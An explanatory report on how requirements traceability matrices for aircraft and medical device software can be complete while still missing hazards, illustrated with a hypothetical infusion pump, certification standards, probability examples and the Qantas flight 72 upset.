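# How requirements traceability matrices can certify form while missing substance

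## What is a requirements traceability matrix, and what do certifiers check in it?

A requirements traceability matrix is a table that links each hazard and requirement of a system to the design, code and tests meant to address it. Companies that write software for aircraft and medical devices maintain one throughout development. The engineers and auditors who approve that software use it to find the evidence that somebody dealt with each safety concern. A small project can keep its matrix in a spreadsheet, but one with thousands of requirements usually needs a database.

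The five rows below are from a traceability matrix for a hypothetical infusion pump, a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse sets.

| Hazard | System requirement | Software requirement | Code unit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump delivers the drug too fast | Delivered rate stays within 5% of the set rate | Compare motor speed with commanded speed ten times a second; stop the motor if it runs more than 5% fast | rate_monitor | Drive the motor at 110% of commanded speed | Motor stopped: pass |
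| Air in the line reaches the vein | Pump stops when there is air in the line | Stop the motor within 0.5 seconds of a signal from the air sensor | air_stop | Simulate a signal from the air sensor | Stopped in 0.3 seconds: pass |
| Blocked line cuts off the drug | Pump warns of a blockage | Sound the alarm when line pressure stays above its limit for 2 seconds | blockage_alarm | Clamp the line | Alarm sounded: pass |
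| Battery dies during an infusion | Pump warns at least 30 minutes before power runs out | Sound the alarm when charge falls to 20% | battery_alarm | Run the battery down to 20% | Alarm sounded: pass |
| Pump accepts a mistyped, dangerous rate | Pump refuses rates above the drug's safe maximum | Reject any rate above the maximum stored for the chosen drug | rate_entry | Enter a rate just above the stored maximum | Rate rejected: pass |

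The second row, read forwards from left to right, starts with the fact that air in a vein can kill. The pump as a whole must therefore stop when air gets into the line, and the software must stop the motor within half a second of a signal from the sensor. The code unit air_stop does this, and when a test feeds it a simulated signal, the motor stops in time. Reading backwards serves other purposes, such as checking whether code is safe to delete. A programmer who wonders about deleting rate_entry can follow the fifth row to the left and find the typing error that prompted it.

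A trace link is a recorded connection between two items. The table has all 25 required links, five in each row, so this matrix has complete traceability, which means that every listed item has the links the applicable standard requires. Because the term covers only listed items, a matrix can have complete traceability even if it leaves out a hazard that nobody wrote down.

NASA's *SWE-052*, the handbook page on two-way tracing for the agency's own software projects, explains that reading the matrix forward reveals design elements that nobody has coded, while reading it backward reveals code that matches no design element. NASA calls an item with no parent an "orphan", and the project team has to discuss each one and either justify it or remove it. An empty cell in the test column means that nobody has tested that requirement.

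Real matrices are more complicated than the pump's, because one requirement may need several units of code and one unit may serve several requirements. George Romanski, who runs a company that verifies aircraft software, said in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014) that many reviewers used to ask his engineers to explain how one layer of requirements related to the next. His company began to treat each link as a document, with a version number, a review status and, where the connection was not obvious, a written explanation. A table that only pairs identifiers records that somebody thought the items belonged together, but it doesn't give the reason.

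*Medical Device Software Traceability*, by Mc Caffery, Casey and colleagues, recounts that tracing began so that customers could follow each of their needs through to a final check before accepting a product. It was later used to manage changes and defects as well. The paper quotes the usual definition of traceability, from a 1994 paper by Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, as the ability to follow "the life of a requirement" forwards and backwards, from its origins to its use. Gotel and Finkelstein had studied why practitioners found this so hard, and they attributed most of the trouble to the period before a requirement enters the specification, when needs are turned into written requirements. The matrices that certifiers see mostly cover what happens to a requirement after it enters the specification.

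### Hazards, two kinds of checking, and safety cases

In this report, a hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. For example, air in the pump's line is a hazard because it can injure the patient.

Verification means checking that the software meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones for safe use. The last test in the pump's table verifies that the pump refuses a rate above the stored maximum. Even if every test in the table passes, validation is still needed to establish whether that maximum is safe for a newborn. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, draws the same distinction with an aircraft's fuel system. The software requirements specify exactly how the system should pump fuel between the tanks, while the safety analysis covers the purpose of the pumping, which is to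 keep the aircraft balanced, its structure within limits and its engines supplied. Software can meet the pumping requirements perfectly and still fail to achieve that purpose.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) take this definition from a British defence standard but remove the adjectives "compelling, comprehensible and valid", because a document can be a safety case without being any of these. Some industries require the developer to write the argument down. In aircraft software certification, the developer mostly satisfies a published list of objectives instead, and the reasons why satisfying them should make the software safe are left implicit. *Explicate ’78* identifies those reasons and presents them in the form of a safety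 case, which makes it an unusually good guide to what the trace links in an aircraft project are supposed to prove.

### The chain of links in aircraft software

DO-178C lists the objectives for aircraft software. The American standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued it as ED-12C. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the software guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. The guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the same as far as practicable. A company that uses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective that applies to its software.

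The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which runs from A to E. A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level according to the worst effect the software could have if it misbehaved. At Level A, that is a catastrophic failure, which would prevent continued safe flight and landing. At Level E, there is no effect on safety. The objective counts for the current edition come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools. Older literature often gives different counts, which are for the previous edition, DO-178B. The last column shows Rushby's counts for that edition.

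| Level | Worst failure condition | Tolerable rate of that condition per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 57 |
| D | Minor | more often than for C | 26 | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | none set | 0 | none |

Holloway and Graydon went through the text level by level and listed seven items that Level B adds to Level C, which matches the increase shown in the table.

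Rushby reconstructs the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, or 100 in all. For none of these to occur in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours (10 million times 100). Nobody can test software for a billion hours, and none of the objectives in DO-178C involves measuring a failure rate. Software at a higher level must meet more objectives, all of them about whether the software is correct. The evidence on whether this makes software safer in practice is mixed.

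The trace links start with the system requirements that the equipment maker assigns to the software. Developers turn these into high-level requirements, which describe how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. They then refine those into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. The source code, test cases, test procedures and test results follow. DO-178C has no column for hazards, so its trace data begin at what was the second column of the pump's table.

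Reviewers often work through the chain with a checklist. One commercial template, *P10.STM Sample* (2023), has a yes-or-no question for each step about whether the trace data show "a bi-directional association" between high-level and low-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code, requirements and test cases, test cases and procedures, and procedures and results. A yes means that the association is documented. Determining whether a test case would catch a violation of its requirement takes a different kind of reading.

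At Level D of DO-178C, according to Holloway and Graydon, a developer must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable to the system requirements. Compliance and traceability are separate objectives with separate paragraph numbers, so a trace link was never meant to count as proof that the lower requirement complies with the higher one. Level B adds a requirement that someone other than the author carry out twelve existing checks. These include the check that high-level requirements comply with system requirements, but no traceability checks. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation, in the guidance or its official supporting material, of why compliance, accuracy and traceability together should be enough.

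Higher levels require more tracing. Level D has objectives for high-level requirements and the finished program but not for low-level requirements, so a Level D matrix can link high-level requirements directly to tests. From Level C upwards, the links also have to run through the low-level requirements and the source code.

### Requirements with no parent

Some requirements, called derived requirements, arise during design and are not directly traceable to a higher-level requirement. Suppose the pump's programmers decide that the motor controller should restart itself if it stops responding for 200 milliseconds, though no system requirement mentions restarts. A restart halfway through an infusion could wipe the pump's count of how much drug the patient has already had, and nobody who analysed the pump's hazards knew that there would be restarts.

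DO-178C deals with this by requiring developers to give derived requirements to the people doing the system safety assessment. This applies to high-level requirements at Levels D to A and to low-level ones at Levels C to A. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the standard's argument depends heavily on this step. The objectives concern correctness, and they support a conclusion about safety only if safety assessors, in a separate process, have seen every requirement and found the whole set adequate. If the assessors receive a list of 400 derived requirements and skim it, the objective may be satisfied, but the safety conclusion is no longer supported.

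NASA is less strict on its own projects. Its handbook advises teams to justify any requirement without a parent, and suggests that a requirement for the interface between two software components may trace to a general entry such as "system implementation" or to the design decision that produced it. Either entry fills the cell in the matrix but gives a safety engineer little information. However, NASA also requires teams to link software requirements to system hazards, a rule it added in a later revision.

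### Who reviews the matrix, and when

In the United States the FAA approves aircraft software, but designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA authorises and the manufacturers employ, do much of the review. Rushby concedes that this can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse". The argument for this arrangement is that delegates know the system better than an outsider could, and that there are more of them. Both advantages matter for checking the matrix, because understanding a trace link requires familiarity with the design, and checking a large number of links requires enough people.

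For years the reviews came in four stages. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), written for DO-178B, set them out:

- a planning review, once the developer had completed most of its plans and standards;
- a development review, typically when at least half of the requirements, design and code existed, at which the reviewer could expect high-level requirements traceable to system requirements, low-level requirements traceable to high-level ones, and code traceable to those;
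- a verification review, typically when at least half of the testing data was ready;
- a final review, after the last build of the software.

Engineers know these as "stages of involvement", or SOI 1 to 4. They were spaced out to catch a bad plan before it produced years of bad documents. Some projects combined stages, and others needed extra ones.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted the text on the four stages "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". Under the replacement, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on the software level, the novelty of the design, the developer's experience and the availability of delegates. The agency and the developer agree on the scope beforehand, and the review can take place at the developer's site or at the reviewer's desk. An experienced developer working with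 a trusted delegate may therefore see few FAA staff.

EASA has applicants submit a specified set of documents and make the rest of the project's data available on request. The trace data are in the second group, so the agency does not automatically receive the matrix.

### The chain of links in medical software

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a standard for medical device software, IEC 62304. The current text is the 2006 edition, amended in 2015. A second edition has been in preparation for years (Johner, 2026, *IEC 62304 2nd Edition*). The committee received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and is preparing another. The Johner Institute expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps no earlier than 2029.

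The standard sorts software into three safety classes, and since the 2015 amendment it has done so by risk. Class A is for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or can do so only where protections outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Where those protections are not enough, the software is Class B if the possible harm is a non-serious injury and Class C if it is death or serious injury. For example, pump software is Class C if it is the only protection against a fatal overdose, but the same software might be in a lower class if the pump also had a mechanical flow limiter. The standard labels each requirement with the classes it applies to. The draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, the first for today's Class A and the second for Classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

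Mc Caffery and colleagues collected the clauses on tracing from the 2006 text. Clause 5.1 requires the manufacturer's development plan to provide for traceability between system requirements, software requirements, tests of the whole software system, and the risk control measures built into the software. Clause 5.2 requires the manufacturer to verify that software requirements trace to system requirements "or other source". Clause 5.7 requires test procedures to trace to software requirements. These three clauses resemble the tracing requirements in DO-178C, but with fewer layers.

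Clause 7.3 has no counterpart in the aviation document. It requires a chain that starts with danger:

1. from the hazardous situation to the software item involved;
2. from the software item to the specific software cause;
3. from the software cause to the risk control measure;
4. from the risk control measure to the verification of that measure.

For the last row of the pump's table, the hazardous situation is a patient receiving a drug at a dangerous rate. The software item is the keypad handler, and the software cause is that it would accept any number if nothing checked it. The control is a comparison with a stored maximum, and the verification is a test in which somebody types a rate just above that maximum. The step from software item to software cause is the valuable one, because an engineer has to write down how the software could cause the hazardous situation and may think of a second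 way, such as an out-of-date drug library.

The clause contains the words "as appropriate", which the standard defines strictly. The manufacturer must do what the clause describes unless it can document a justification for not doing so. An auditor who finds a gap in the chain should therefore also find a written justification for it.

The IEC writes the standard but does not certify compliance with it. Audits may be done internally or by an outside body. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) defines compliance as carrying out all the processes, activities and tasks for the software's class. The auditor determines compliance by inspecting the required documents, including the risk management file, and assessing the processes. In the United States, the matrix also goes to the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration guidance that Mc Caffery and colleagues reviewed called for a traceability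 analysis in applications for devices of moderate or major concern, which had to link identified hazards to the implementation and testing of the measures meant to control them.

### Where each standard stops

Neither standard contains a method for finding hazards. In aviation, that work follows two other documents, ARP4761 for the safety assessment and ARP4754A for the development of the aircraft and its systems. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* notes that ARP4754A now has a successor, ARP4754B. Under these documents, engineers work down from the aircraft to its systems and subsystems, considering at each step what could fail and changing the design to remove the danger or make it rarer. Eventually, according to Rushby, they reach components whose insides they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for these components and demand only that the components meet them. Software is such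 a component, so the matrix starts from its requirements, after the safety analysis has ended.

Holloway and Graydon warn that if the requirements given to the software team fail to account for a known hazardous state, or even require the system to enter one, following DO-178C faithfully may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. They add that the airborne software community understands this well, and that adopting DO-178C alone would be risky in an industry where software developers write their own requirements. The software team is also given the software's level. If software that should be Level A is assigned Level D, it has to meet 26 objectives instead of 71, and its matrix can be complete for Level D.

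Medicine divides the work in nearly the same way. Hazard analysis belongs to ISO 14971, the general standard on risk management for medical devices. IEC 62304 refers to that standard and adds what it describes as "minor additional" requirements for software, mainly about identifying how software contributes to a hazard. A medical software team therefore takes part in the analysis, while an aviation software team need only hand over its derived requirements. But the starting list of hazards comes from the ISO process, and in the 2007 edition that Mc Caffery and colleagues quote, traceability is limited to showing that the manufacturer has applied risk management to "each identified hazard".

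IEC 62304 also does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. Other standards, including IEC 60601-1 and IEC 82304-1, cover these for the whole product. A manufacturer can therefore pass an IEC 62304 audit with no findings without anyone having checked, under that standard, whether a tired nurse can use the pump safely.

| | Aircraft software | Medical device software |
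|---|---|---|
| Software standard | DO-178C | IEC 62304 |
| Grading | Levels A to E | Classes A to C |
| Trace chain begins at | System requirements assigned to the software | System requirements, and separately the hazardous situation |
| Trace chain ends at | Test results | Verification of the risk control measure |
| Hazards come from | ARP4761 and ARP4754A/B | ISO 14971 |
| Validation of the whole product | Outside the software standard | Outside the software standard |

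The letters run in opposite directions, incidentally. Level A is the most dangerous aircraft software and Class A the least dangerous medical software.

### What a reviewer sees in a sample

Certifiers sample a large matrix rather than read every link. The FAA's 2018 order describes sampling, which means inspecting "a representative set" of the project's data, as the primary means of assessing compliance. Its first example is tracing a system requirement through software requirements, design, source code and object code to the tests and their results.

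A reviewer who does this can readily find missing links, links to a superseded version of a requirement, and links to a test that nobody has run. The reviewer can also question the engineers, since one who cannot explain why two items are connected probably did not think much about the connection. Coverage records show which parts of the code ran during the tests. Romanski explains that if tests written only from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, then either the requirements are incomplete or the program does something that nobody specified. This is one of the few ways to find a missing requirement from the records, and it works only when a programmer has already written code for the function that the requirements left out.

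A reviewer who checks only a sample of rows can miss the bad ones. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows, ten of them contain a test that does not really check its requirement, and the reviewer picks 50 rows at random. The chance of missing all ten is about 60%. Larger samples help, and so does choosing the rows that matter most. But no sample of rows, however large, can include a hazard that has no row. In practice, someone spots such an omission by knowing about pumps or aircraft, or by comparing the matrix with a hazard analysis that lists the hazard.

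Even when no link is broken and no row is missing, a matrix can fail to show that a software requirement satisfies the system requirement it is linked to. In the fourth row of the pump's table, the system requirement is a warning at least 30 minutes before power runs out, the software requirement is an alarm at 20% charge, and the test confirms that the alarm triggers at 20%. The row doesn't show whether 20% charge lasts 30 minutes on a three-year-old battery with the motor working against a stiff line. A reviewer who checks only for links will pass the row, but one who asks for the battery's discharge curve may not.

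One of those reviewers is doing a compliance audit, which checks that the required documents and activities exist and follow the rules, while the other is doing a substantive assessment, which checks whether the safety claim is true. DO-178C allows a substantive assessment, since compliance between layers of requirements is itself an objective and reviewers may examine it as closely as they like, but it doesn't require a full one. Holloway and Graydon point out that no objective directly requires showing that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. They suspect that some developers report a much harder time than others partly because individual assessors differ in how much proof they demand.

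The FAA's wording has moved slightly further from the hazard analysis. Its 2011 order included the analyses behind the system's safety classification and software level among the examples of what a reviewer might sample, and it called for the planning review to assess the applicant's safety assessment and failure conditions. The 2018 order has neither passage. Other specialists still review the safety assessment as part of certifying the aircraft, but a software reviewer who follows the 2018 order's list of examples can trace a requirement to its last test result without opening the analysis the requirement came from.

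## How can every row be filled in and a hazard still be missed?

The usual score for a matrix is the share of required links that are present. A score of 100%, or complete traceability, means that every listed hazard has a linked requirement and every requirement has a linked test.

Suppose the infusion pump has 13 hazards and its makers have listed 12, each with a requirement and a test. The score is the share of listed hazards that have all their links, which is 12/12, or 100%. The matrix covers 12/13 of the actual hazards, or 92%. Leaving a hazard off the list cannot lower the score, because the score counts only listed hazards. Nobody at the company can calculate the 92%, because nobody there knows about the thirteenth hazard.

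Finding the hazard temporarily lowers the score. If an engineer thinks of it a month before the audit and adds a row, the score drops from 100% to 92% until somebody writes a requirement and a test, even though the company now understands its pump better. Deleting the row would bring the score back to 100%. Every hazard also counts equally toward the score, regardless of severity. If the thirteenth hazard is the one most likely to kill a patient, the matrix covers much less than 92% of the danger.

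### How far a hazard list can fall short

Nobody has a true count of the hazards in a real product, but a hospital experiment gives some idea of how many a list can leave out. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same day for a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the steps in the service.

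One group used a structured brainstorm, in which the facilitators asked "what if" questions about each step, and listed 61 risks in two hours. The other group considered how each step could fail, rated each failure for likelihood and severity, and listed 72 risks in six hours. Of those 72, only 16 had a full match on the first group's list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. The second group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis, but none of the 12 had a full match on the first group's list. Yet nine of the ten participants said that their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

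We can estimate how many risks two lists both missed from how much the lists overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many in the next catch are marked. If partial matches count as half, the longer list contained 37% of the risks on the shorter one. If its 72 risks were also 37% of all the risks in the service, there were about 195 in total. Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples and got 190. The two lists together have about 110 different risks, so a complete matrix built from both would score 100% while covering about 58% of the estimated 190.

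The estimate is rough because it assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to end up on both lists, so the true total could well be higher. But the participants had never used these methods, they had only a few hours, and many of the risks were clerical slips. A pump manufacturer with months and an experienced safety team should do better. Still, the use of two methods doesn't explain all the differences between the lists. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and still had only a few risks in common.

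Some omissions resulted from the limits of the analysis. The diagram of steps covered only work that the service itself controlled, but earlier incident investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. In the longer workshop, somebody asked whether patients understood their treatment. The group "parked" the question because it did not fit the structure of the method, and it never reached the final list.

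Using several hazard analysis methods would help, but it isn't the norm, at least in radiotherapy. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, and 49 of them used a single method.

### Eight ways to miss a danger with a complete matrix

An incomplete hazard list is only one way a pump could injure somebody even though its matrix has every link. The table gives eight, with an invented example of each.

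| What went wrong | Example | Could a careful reader of the matrix catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the hazard | When a nurse takes the tube out of the pump, the drug runs in freely under gravity | No, unless the reader already knows about this hazard |
| The linked requirement is wrong or too weak | The blockage alarm has to sound at 50 decibels, which nobody can hear on a busy ward | Yes, with some knowledge of wards |
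| The link joins items that have no bearing on each other | The hazard of air in the line leads to a requirement about recording air-filter changes | Yes, by reading both items |
| A derived requirement escapes safety review | Programmers make the keypad ignore presses for three seconds after each screen change, which disables the stop key | Partly: the missing parent shows, but the missing review may not |
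| The test checks the wording and not the danger | The air test feeds the software a simulated signal, but the real sensor misses small bubbles | Yes, by opening the test procedure |
| A change leaves old links standing | The company switches to a wider tube, which carries more drug per turn of the motor, and keeps the old test result | Only if links and results carry dates or versions |
| Two correct functions interact badly | A blockage stops the motor, and the power saver then switches off the idle pump, alarm included | Rarely, since each row is correct |
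| An assumption about users or surroundings has no row | The software expects the patient's weight in kilograms, and the ward's scales show pounds | No, unless the reader knows the ward |

#### Wrong links, weak requirements and narrow tests

The link from air in the line to air-filter records is absurd, but a program that checks the matrix for completeness will accept it because it joins a hazard to a requirement, as the project's tracing plan asks. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) defines a "wrong trace link" by the types of the linked items and the route between them, regardless of what the items mean. For example, a link is wrong if it joins two items directly where the plan calls for a chain through an intermediate one.

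*TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how common invalid links were in one car project. The requirements concerned fault codes, which a car's control units set when, for example, an expected message stops arriving. Engineers had linked 1,320 requirements, most of them about a single message or signal, to 48 more detailed ones that each covered many. Two researchers checked whether the detailed requirement in each of the 2,132 links covered the message, signal or fault in the other requirement. In 219 links, about 10%, it did not. If one in ten links in the pump's matrix were invalid, and the errors fell at random, about four in ten of its five-link rows would contain at least one invalid link.

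That rate comes from a single project in which the message names differed by only a few characters, so it may be unusually high. The errors were easy to recognise, however, once somebody compared the two texts. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly before they discussed any disputed cases. A language model that had seen examples of valid and invalid links gave the same answer as they did for 98.87% of the links. (A program that simply called every link valid would have scored about 90%.)

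A weak requirement is harder to spot because the two items do belong together. The pump's designers start with the need for a nurse to learn that the line is blocked. This becomes "the pump warns of a blockage", and then "sound the alarm at 50 decibels". Each step seems a reasonable way to make the previous one more specific, but the pump can meet the last requirement without the nurse learning of the blockage. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly treat this as a general problem in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*. One of their principles is that developers must preserve the intent of the safety requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones.

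In Rushby's terms, the quiet alarm is "correct", because it meets its stated requirement, but not "perfect", because it does not meet the requirement it should have had. From incident reports and anecdotal evidence, Rushby concludes that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. These requirements had been through a process that demands evidence of both compliance and traceability.

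Tests share the weaknesses of the requirements they come from. The requirement for air in the line starts from a signal, so its test starts from a simulated one. The test passes, but it doesn't show whether a string of small bubbles would produce a signal. A reader who sees only the word "pass" has no reason to worry, whereas most engineers who read the procedure would ask who had tested the sensor.

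#### Late decisions and later changes

A reader tracing the matrix backwards will notice that the keypad delay has no parent requirement. But even if the project has a record of sending the requirement to the safety team, a reader can't tell from it whether anybody connected a three-second delay with the stop key. Hawkins and colleagues cover dangers of this sort in a separate principle, which requires developers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software itself. A team could preserve the intent of every original safety requirement and still introduce a new hazard.

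Links also go out of date. Engineers on the car project told Niu and colleagues that people did not always update the detailed requirements when a higher-level one changed, and that a link could remain after its requirement had been deleted or merged. The company spent several weeks each year checking its links by hand. Fitting a wider tube to the pump changes none of the text in the row. The motor still turns at the commanded speed and the overspeed test still passes, but each turn delivers more drug. Romanski's practice of versioning every link would help here only if somebody at the company realises that changing the tube affects a requirement about the motor.

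#### Dangers that lie between rows or outside them

Each row traces one hazard to its control, but a harmful interaction involves at least two rows. The pump's five rows make 10 possible pairs. A system with 1,000 requirements has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, which is too many to give each its own row. Most combinations are harmless, and engineers narrow them down by checking which functions share a motor, a battery or a screen. The matrix doesn't show what the functions share, so engineers need a diagram of the design.

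Aviation regulators certify only complete aircraft and engines because of the interactions between their systems. Rushby explains that many hazardous situations have come from unanticipated interactions between supposedly separate systems, often after a fault in one of them, and adds that these interactions may now be too complex to examine effectively. Holloway and Graydon raise a related concern, questioning whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate processes as software takes over more functions and becomes more entangled with the rest of the aircraft.

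Assumptions are easy to leave out because they don't look like requirements. Software that calculates a dose from the patient's weight may be flawless, and its tests will all use kilograms. But if the nurse enters the weight in pounds, the patient gets about 2.2 times the intended dose. "The nurse enters kilograms" is a statement about the nurse, so no code unit implements it and no software test verifies it. Similarly, pilots can misunderstand what an aircraft's automation is doing. According to Rushby, software certification does not deal with these misunderstandings, although poor design often causes them.

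#### How much to expect of a careful reader

The last column of the table is probably optimistic. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) includes a short paper by researchers who gave people program-generated draft matrices to correct. The researchers expected the analysts to improve the drafts, but the experiment showed that this expectation was false. Correcting a program's draft is a different job from reviewing a finished matrix for a regulator, and a certifier is likely to know more about the product. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a person who reads every row will find the bad ones.

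### How much should a complete matrix change an assessor's mind?

Suppose an assessor is judging 1,000 systems, and 20% of them have a serious gap, meaning a dangerous hazard that the system does not adequately control. Suppose 85% of the systems with a gap have complete matrices, compared with 95% of the rest. These figures are invented, and they assume that careful tracing is somewhat linked to careful engineering.

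| | Complete matrix | Incomplete matrix | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious gap | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| No serious gap | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a serious gap | 18% | 43% | 20% |

Before opening the matrix, the assessor should put the chance of a serious gap at 20%. If the matrix is complete, the chance falls by only about 2 percentage points, to 18%, because 170 of the 930 systems with complete matrices have a gap. If it is incomplete, the chance rises by about 23 points, to 43%, because 30 of the 70 systems with incomplete matrices have one.

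The two results differ so much because complete matrices are common among both safe and unsafe systems. A system with a gap is almost as likely as one without to have a complete matrix (85% divided by 95%, or 0.89 times as likely), but it is three times as likely to have an incomplete one (15% divided by 5%). Also, since 93% of the 1,000 systems have complete matrices, the chance of a gap among those systems can't be far from the 20% average for all of them.

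The size of the effect depends on the inputs, some more than others. The first row of this table repeats the original case.

| Systems with a serious gap | Complete matrices among those | Complete matrices among the rest | Chance of a gap if complete | Chance of a gap if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 95% | 18% | 43% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 85% | 95% | 47% | 75% |
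| 20% | 50% | 95% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 99% | 99.5% | 19.9% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 11% | 21% |

Assuming a higher or lower rate of gaps raises or lowers both answers, but a complete matrix still makes only a small difference. How often unsafe systems have complete matrices matters more. If only half of them do, seeing a complete matrix lowers the estimated chance of a gap from 20% to 12%. If they have complete matrices as often as safe systems do, the assessor learns nothing from whether the matrix is complete.

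The rates are probably close, because an unlisted hazard leaves no cell empty. Any connection between missed hazards and empty cells has to be indirect. For example, a rushed team might both overlook hazards and forget to link tests. The connection is weaker if the company knows that an auditor will look for empty cells, because somebody will fill them in before the audit whether or not the engineering is any good. The row with 99% and 99.5% represents an approval system where nearly everybody does this. In that system, a complete matrix lowers the chance of a gap by about a tenth of a percentage point.

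The last row reverses the asymmetry. Hardly anyone has a complete matrix, so having one is meaningful evidence against a gap, while an incomplete one barely raises the chance of a gap. Some fields may be closer to this case. Rempel recounts an analysis of medical device submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration, in which almost all had serious tracing deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links and links with unclear purposes. An assessor who sees mostly incomplete matrices should therefore be slow to treat an empty cell as a sign of danger, and can give a complete matrix somewhat more credit.

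A complete matrix shows that every listed hazard has a test, and it shows the assessor which test procedure to open for each one. The calculation leaves out that second benefit because it treats the matrix as a single yes-or-no fact. In slides from a talk, Rushby (2017) makes a similar complaint about attempts to quantify confidence in safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway had examined 12 proposed methods and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' own examples. In Rushby's interpretation, the methods treat an argument as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. The 18% figure has the same limitation. It would be the same whether the assessor had only counted the links or had opened the air test and found that nobody had ever put a bubble in front of the sensor.

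## What went wrong in aircraft with approved software?

Regulators had approved the software in all the aircraft discussed below. Accident reports seldom reproduce the traceability matrix, so the approval is usually the best public evidence about tracing. DO-178B, published in 1992, required trace links, so a regulator that approved software under it accepted that the links existed. Complete traceability is therefore a fair inference in some of these cases, but no published matrix proves it in any of them.

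### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, with 315 people on board, when its nose suddenly dropped. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

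The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced both drops to how the flight control computers handled measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, so the computers had to lower the nose whenever it passed a set limit. They received the angle from three data units, each with its own sensor.

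For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which limits the harm from a single faulty unit. Angle of attack needed different treatment because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1. Airbus therefore had the computers average the values from units 1 and 2 and compare them with unit 3. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

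The weakness was that when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the current average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with anything. The table shows a simplified version of the first drop, with angles from Airbus's simulation of it.

| Time since the first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Average of units 1 and 2 |
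| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Unit 1 disagrees, so the computers hold the last good figure |
| 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Still holding |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Holding ends, and the computers accept the new average |

Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject unit 1. At 26°, the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail) by 10°. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but this had no effect for about two seconds.

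Airbus's safety assessment of the flight control system, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, included a pitch-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew". Airbus classified this as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The assessment gave one way for wrong angle data to cause it, two data units failing at the same moment, and put the probability below one in a billion flight hours. It did not include a single unit sending spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A matrix row for this hazard could have had a requirement, code and a passed test without showing that a cause was missing.

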